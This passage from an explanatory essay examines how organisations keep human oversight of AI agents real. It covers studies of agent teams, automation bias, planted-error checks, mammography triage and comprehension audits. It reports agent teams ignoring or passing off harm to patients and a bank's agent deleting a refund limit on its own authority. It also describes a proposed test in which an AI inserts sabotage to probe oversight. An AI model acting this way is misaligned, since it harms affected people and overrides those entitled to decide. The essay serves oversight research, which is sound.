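Carbon's guide advises an owner who leaves a review to someone else to suggest a specific person, because otherwise every owner may assume that another will approve the change. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People do less about a problem when others could also act, and AI agents do something similar.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even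 perfect software would have had to treat 27 of them to reach 95 percent, at an average cost of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

Teams of agents generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so greater capability did not consistently widen or narrow the gap.

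Each coder worked on one module, and teams were less likely to test the whole system. When agents found that the system would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Because agents stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often what users want, nobody was in charge of the result.

The researchers tried several remedies. The table shows estimates for the sepsis task across all five models.

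| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points, possibly chance | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

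The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished system and let it change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have made agents more cautious without making them test more. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible.

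Both remedies together also worked best on the news task, although the link between the agents' behaviour and the safety gap was weaker there. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised one model's ethics scores above those of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic. The researchers also did not randomly assign which teams tested or fixed their software, so the last column is not proof of what caused the gains.

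### Information or authority?

The safety lead complicates Garicano's argument because it was an AI, and giving it authority over other agents' work helped. Looking after a whole system may therefore require a named owner with the power to repair it, but not necessarily a human one.

The lead could not settle how much money a hospital should spend to catch one more case of sepsis, because the instructions set two conflicting goals without ranking them. A single agent made a more cautious choice than a team, but no hospital had authorized either to make it.

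A useful test is whether people would still disagree if they all knew the same facts. If not, they only need shared information.

| Part of coordination | Example at the bank | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a change | Tell the payments team that an agent wants to delete the limit | Shared information |
| Preserving reasons | Record that the card network repays older disputes | Shared information that someone or something keeps current |
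| Applying a standard | Make all refund code use the same checks | Shared information and automated tests |
| Looking after the whole | Test refunds after several agents have changed the code | A named owner, human or AI, who can make repairs |
| Changing a standard | Decide whether to pay refunds after 90 days | A person's authority |
| Settling a conflict | Choose between the support and finance teams | A person's authority |

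The double refunds happened because people lacked information, since nobody at the bank wanted to pay customers twice. AI could do the information-sharing part of coordination better than people do, provided someone tells it about the arrangement with the card network.

Whether to pay late refunds at all is a different matter, because the support and finance teams could know every relevant fact and still want different things. A person with authority over both could let an AI apply a general policy instead of deciding each case, but the teams have to know there is something to decide. The bank's agent settled the question in the support team's favour by deleting the limit, and the finance team would have found out from the accounts.

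## Which arrangements keep human control real?

The bank's approval step failed partly because of how the bank had set it up, which an organisation can change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Some changes, such as hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, affect a single check. Others change which cases people look at, or move their attention from individual cases to the process that produces them.

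### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who see an AI's verdict first tend to move towards it, so an organisation can make them record their own before they see the AI's. The bank's engineer would open the change without the summary, write down whether to merge it, and then read the agents' conclusions.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Some saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took about as long overall. Although the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, those who saw its assessment immediately were only marginally more accurate than those who judged first, because they also followed its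 mistakes.

Judging first had a drawback, though. Radiologists who judged first rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed, even though the disagreement was a useful warning sign. In those cases, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong about the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66 percent got it right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the advice first. The first group then saw the wrong advice and had to confirm or modify it. Their accuracy fell to 43 percent in their final verdicts, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34 percent at the same step.

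The independent judgments were much better, but the procedure let reviewers abandon them. An organisation could instead keep each reviewer's first verdict on record and send every disagreement with the AI to a second person. That would also show how often the AI changes reviewers' minds.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice helps less, or even does harm, when the AI is usually right. In the two cases where the advice was correct, 63 percent of people who had seen it judged both correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who judged unaided. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an experiment in which the order made no significant difference to accuracy, and research in which experts who judged first made too little use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

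*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which diagnostic accuracy was 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 percent when it gave a second opinion, and 75 percent with traditional resources. But The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that an AI giving a second opinion often mirrored the doctor's thinking, despite instructions to reason independently. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should hide the person's verdict from the AI as well.

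The main drawback is that reviewers have to do the review themselves. The radiologists in Fogliato's study had to look at each X-ray anyway, but an engineer who can no longer start from a summary may need much longer to review a large code change. An engineer in a hurry can also record "approve" as a first verdict without reading anything.

### Giving a reason for agreeing

Objecting usually takes more effort than approving, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment extra effort made people object less. An organisation could reduce the difference in effort by requiring people to give a reason when they approve, as well as when they object.

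The question has to be specific, because a reviewer can easily answer "Why do you approve?" with "looks good". Asking "What was the 90-day limit for, and how do you know?" would have made the bank's engineer notice that the summary gave no reason for the limit. Stripe's agents produce 1,300 changes a week, so at two minutes per approval, such questions would take about 43 hours a week.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Beck's experiment did not test whether making agreement harder helps people find real faults. Some reviewers might object to sound changes because objecting had become relatively easy. Others might have an AI write the reason, and the organisation would have a more detailed record even though no person had done the review.

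### Planting known errors

Neither of these changes measures how many errors reviewers catch. To measure how many threats security officers catch, airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. Officers press a button when they see something suspicious and immediately learn whether the software inserted it. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags, and EU rules require extra training for officers who catch too few of the inserted images.

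In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were one standard deviation better at catching planted images had almost 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

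The scores were less useful for estimating what share of real threats an officer would find, because officers caught 79 percent of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones. Some planted images look artificial, and officers may come to recognise those they have seen before.

Measuring one person's performance also takes many planted items. One airport needed about 100 per officer for a rough comparison between officers, and over 200 on average to reach the reliability that experts recommend when a score affects someone's job. The number rose over the four years because most officers had become good at spotting the images, which left smaller differences between them.

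Suppose the bank plants faults in 3 percent of code changes and removes them before anything is merged. An engineer who reviews 50 changes a week would take more than a year to see 100 planted faults, but a team of 20 would see that many in less than a month. If the team caught about half of them, the bank would know the team's catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Planted faults are therefore much better for testing a review process than for ranking individual reviewers.

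Planting errors may also improve the checking itself, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 percent of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 practice displays with feedback helped students find more of the real targets without a noticeable increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on the planted targets closely resembling the real ones.

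This is a serious limitation for the bank. Planting missing tests and misspelled variables would train engineers to look for those, but the refund change was dangerous because of an arrangement outside the code. To plant that kind of fault, the bank would need someone who knew about the card network. Asking experienced staff for faults based on past failures would help, since a general-purpose test is likely to leave these out.

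More alertness can also produce more false alarms. In an experiment with simulated tumours, Chen and Howe (2016, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*) replaced the second of two readers with extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 percent. Participants found more tumours but also raised more false alarms, and they were no better at telling images with tumours from images without them. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in clinics. The participants were not radiologists and the groups were small, but the result shows why the bank should also record how often engineers reject changes known to be sound. Without both rates, it can't tell whether the check meets the break-even condition. The airport data had the same gap, because officers reject many bags for harmless reasons such as oversized bottles.

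### Letting risk decide how many people look

Spreading attention evenly is wasteful if some cases are much riskier than others. The best evidence for an alternative comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI determined how many radiologists read each one.

The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

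Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI arrangement reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. If standard screening takes 200 readings for every 100 women, that leaves about 112. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the numbers of cancers found, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

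| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These are the cancers that screening missed or that grew too quickly for it to catch. They are also needed to calculate sensitivity:

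sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent.

Few studies of human–AI review have data this good. When an auditor clears an account or a moderator leaves a post up, usually nobody checks later whether the decision was right. But a missed breast cancer often becomes apparent within two years, even if the AI gave the scan a low score and the radiologist agreed, so the researchers could count errors among the cases that nobody had flagged. They also compared two complete arrangements, so the results include the effects of any automation bias the AI caused in the radiologists.

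The result is still weaker than the university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20 percent, so they could conclude that the AI arrangement was not much worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

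The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it depends partly on the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks such cancers are unlikely to explain the result, because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis in which the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups, so more false alarms don't explain the gain either.

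The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating radiologists by risk and how much from marking suspicious areas, because it introduced both at once. At least one radiologist still read each scan. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study of a strategy in which no radiologist reads the low-risk scans. The strategy cut the workload by 62 percent for standard mammograms, but recalls rose, and the researchers called for more work on its legal and safety implications.

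The main objection to any such arrangement is that the AI's blind spots determine where people stop looking. In the comparison of AI versions, each version gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, the rest would have gone to a single radiologist. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5 percent, compared with 87.1), so a software update can change who gets a second reader even if nobody changes the rule.

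Good outcome data also take a long time to collect. The trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and the final results appeared in 2026. A software company might replace its AI reviewer several times in that period.

The bank could copy the design on a smaller scale. It could randomly send some changes through a risk-based process and the rest through its usual one, then trace every later fault to the process that let it through, including faults in changes the AI had rated as safe. But faults in refund code don't come to light as reliably as tumours do, so the bank would have to look for double refunds. In the meantime, it could also require two human reviewers for every change affecting payments.

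### Testing whether people understand

Better checks don't help much if the reviewers no longer understand the system. Lin and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold of understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues have designed a way to enforce one at companies that develop advanced AI. In their comprehension audits, independent examiners test what people know about work they are responsible for. The process has six stages:

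1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend an extended period at the company and learn how its systems work.
2. They follow its projects and watch for signs of declining attention, such as fewer review comments.
3. They select a piece of work, either at random or because of a warning sign. It might be an experiment or a new training method, and could include hundreds of AI agent runs.
4. They call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to 90 minutes. The staff can use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.
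5. They grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The company can appeal. After a failure, it must pause every release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands it.
6. A review board looks for trends and checks that auditors grade consistently.

Repeated failures have harsher consequences, including suspending a team's permission to release anything and withdrawing earlier releases. But the company is not allowed to punish individuals, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

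For each important aspect, at least one person in the group must be able to answer questions, but nobody has to understand everything. The group must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process it followed, and be reasonably familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, since even experts often can't.

Follow-up questions matter because a summary is often enough to answer the first one. From the summary alone, the bank's engineer could have said that the change lets customers claim refunds after 90 days. But if an auditor then asked what used to happen to a dispute on day 91, an engineer who had relied on the summary wouldn't know.

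### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share p of a company's work would fail an audit. If auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance c of finding at least one failure, they therefore need:

n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99 percent chance of finding a failure, n is ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75), or just over 16, which rounds up to 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

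| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would be a modest number for a large company and enough to expose a widespread loss of understanding. They would give much less reassurance about a smaller problem. If one piece of work in ten would fail an audit, there is a 17 percent chance that every audit passes.

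The formula also holds only if auditors recognise every failure they encounter. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25 percent looks like 12.5 percent, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors could miss that many failures if staff are good at talking about code they barely know.

A pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting onboarding and system access. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, mostly spent preparing and following the company's work.

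No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the "lack of real-world experience" and say that the grading rules need refinement. Their pilot would measure cost and whether auditors agree with each other. If it found few gaps, however, that could mean either that the staff understood their work well or that the audit was bad at detecting ignorance. The pilot could test this by including a few people who had only read an AI's summary of the work, without telling the auditors. If those people passed, the audit would be measuring how well people can repeat a summary.

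The auditors might also have reasons to be lenient, especially if the company pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company does not choose. They also hope that the prospect of an audit will make staff study their work more carefully. That is plausible, but imposing accountability on professional pilots did not significantly change how they used automation.

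Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies should require human understanding until there is strong evidence that AI review is adequate alone. This is their reply to the objection that better AI could make human understanding unnecessary. Their position puts the burden of proof on the companies, which seems reasonable when a mistake could affect every later model. But spending 45 hours of an expert's time on each audit would be hard to justify for an internal tool that is easy to repair.

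### Controlling the process instead of each case

When there is too much work for people to check it all, they can exercise control by writing the specification, the tests, the thresholds for escalation and the conditions under which work must stop, then examining a sample of the results. Boris Cherny, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, describes the fourth step of AI adoption as one in which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

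Checking a sample can work well when faults are common enough to show up in it and easy enough to repair afterwards. Suppose the bank's agents merge 1,000 changes a week and engineers closely examine 50 of them. If the engineers find three or more faulty changes, all merging stops.

| Faulty changes that week | Share of all changes | Chance that the rule stops the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1% |
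| 50 | 5% | 46% |
| 100 | 10% | 89% |

The rule seldom causes an unnecessary stop when 1 percent of changes are faulty, and it usually causes a stop within a week if that rises to 10 percent. The engineers do one-twentieth of the work that reviewing every change would take. But by the time the rule causes a stop, about 100 faulty changes have already gone in. If the engineers catch only half the faults in the changes they review, a week with 100 faulty changes looks to them like one with 50, and the chance of a stop falls to 46 percent.

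The bank also can no longer claim that a person looked at a given change. A single change that will cause serious harm has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, and finding it would not trigger the rule anyway. Sampling therefore suits harms that build up gradually. For a change that could pay out millions in a night, the bank needs a check before the merge or a limit on the software's payouts.

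Sampling also doesn't help if the specification is wrong. If the specification leaves out the card network, engineers who check the changes against it will approve the change that causes double refunds, however many changes they sample.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more broadly against relying on these methods. It says that reviewing outputs misses many of AI's errors, that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions for agents built to handle open-ended tasks, and that thorough testing is too expensive for most organisations that use agents. It concludes that people have to assess agents' actions as they happen. The argument is strong for actions that are hard to reverse but weaker for changes the bank can undo in a minute, because watching every agent would bring back the workload that sampling was meant to reduce.

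A partial answer is to check the agents' work against independent evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers and illustrates the first with air traffic control. Controllers follow the AI's conflict alerts but also compare them with physical instruments and the flight strips that record each aircraft's details. Discrepancies can reveal an AI error. The bank could similarly compare each day's refunds with the card network's payments. This would expose the double refunds by the next morning, even if everyone who reviewed the code had misunderstood it.

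An organisation can also test its whole oversight process by trying to get sabotage past it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes instructing an AI to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses in a realistic copy of a company's systems, then recording the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight detects. The paper rates this test's feasibility as low to moderate because building a realistic copy and logging every attempt takes considerable work. A high detection rate would show that the oversight can catch the kinds of sabotage tested, though conditions in everyday work may differ from those in the test.

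Finally, a stopping rule works only if somebody is willing to enforce it. A manager with a release due that afternoon may dismiss three faulty changes in a sample of 50 as bad luck and continue. The bank should decide in advance who can restart the agents and what that person must check first, and it should not choose the manager whose release is waiting.
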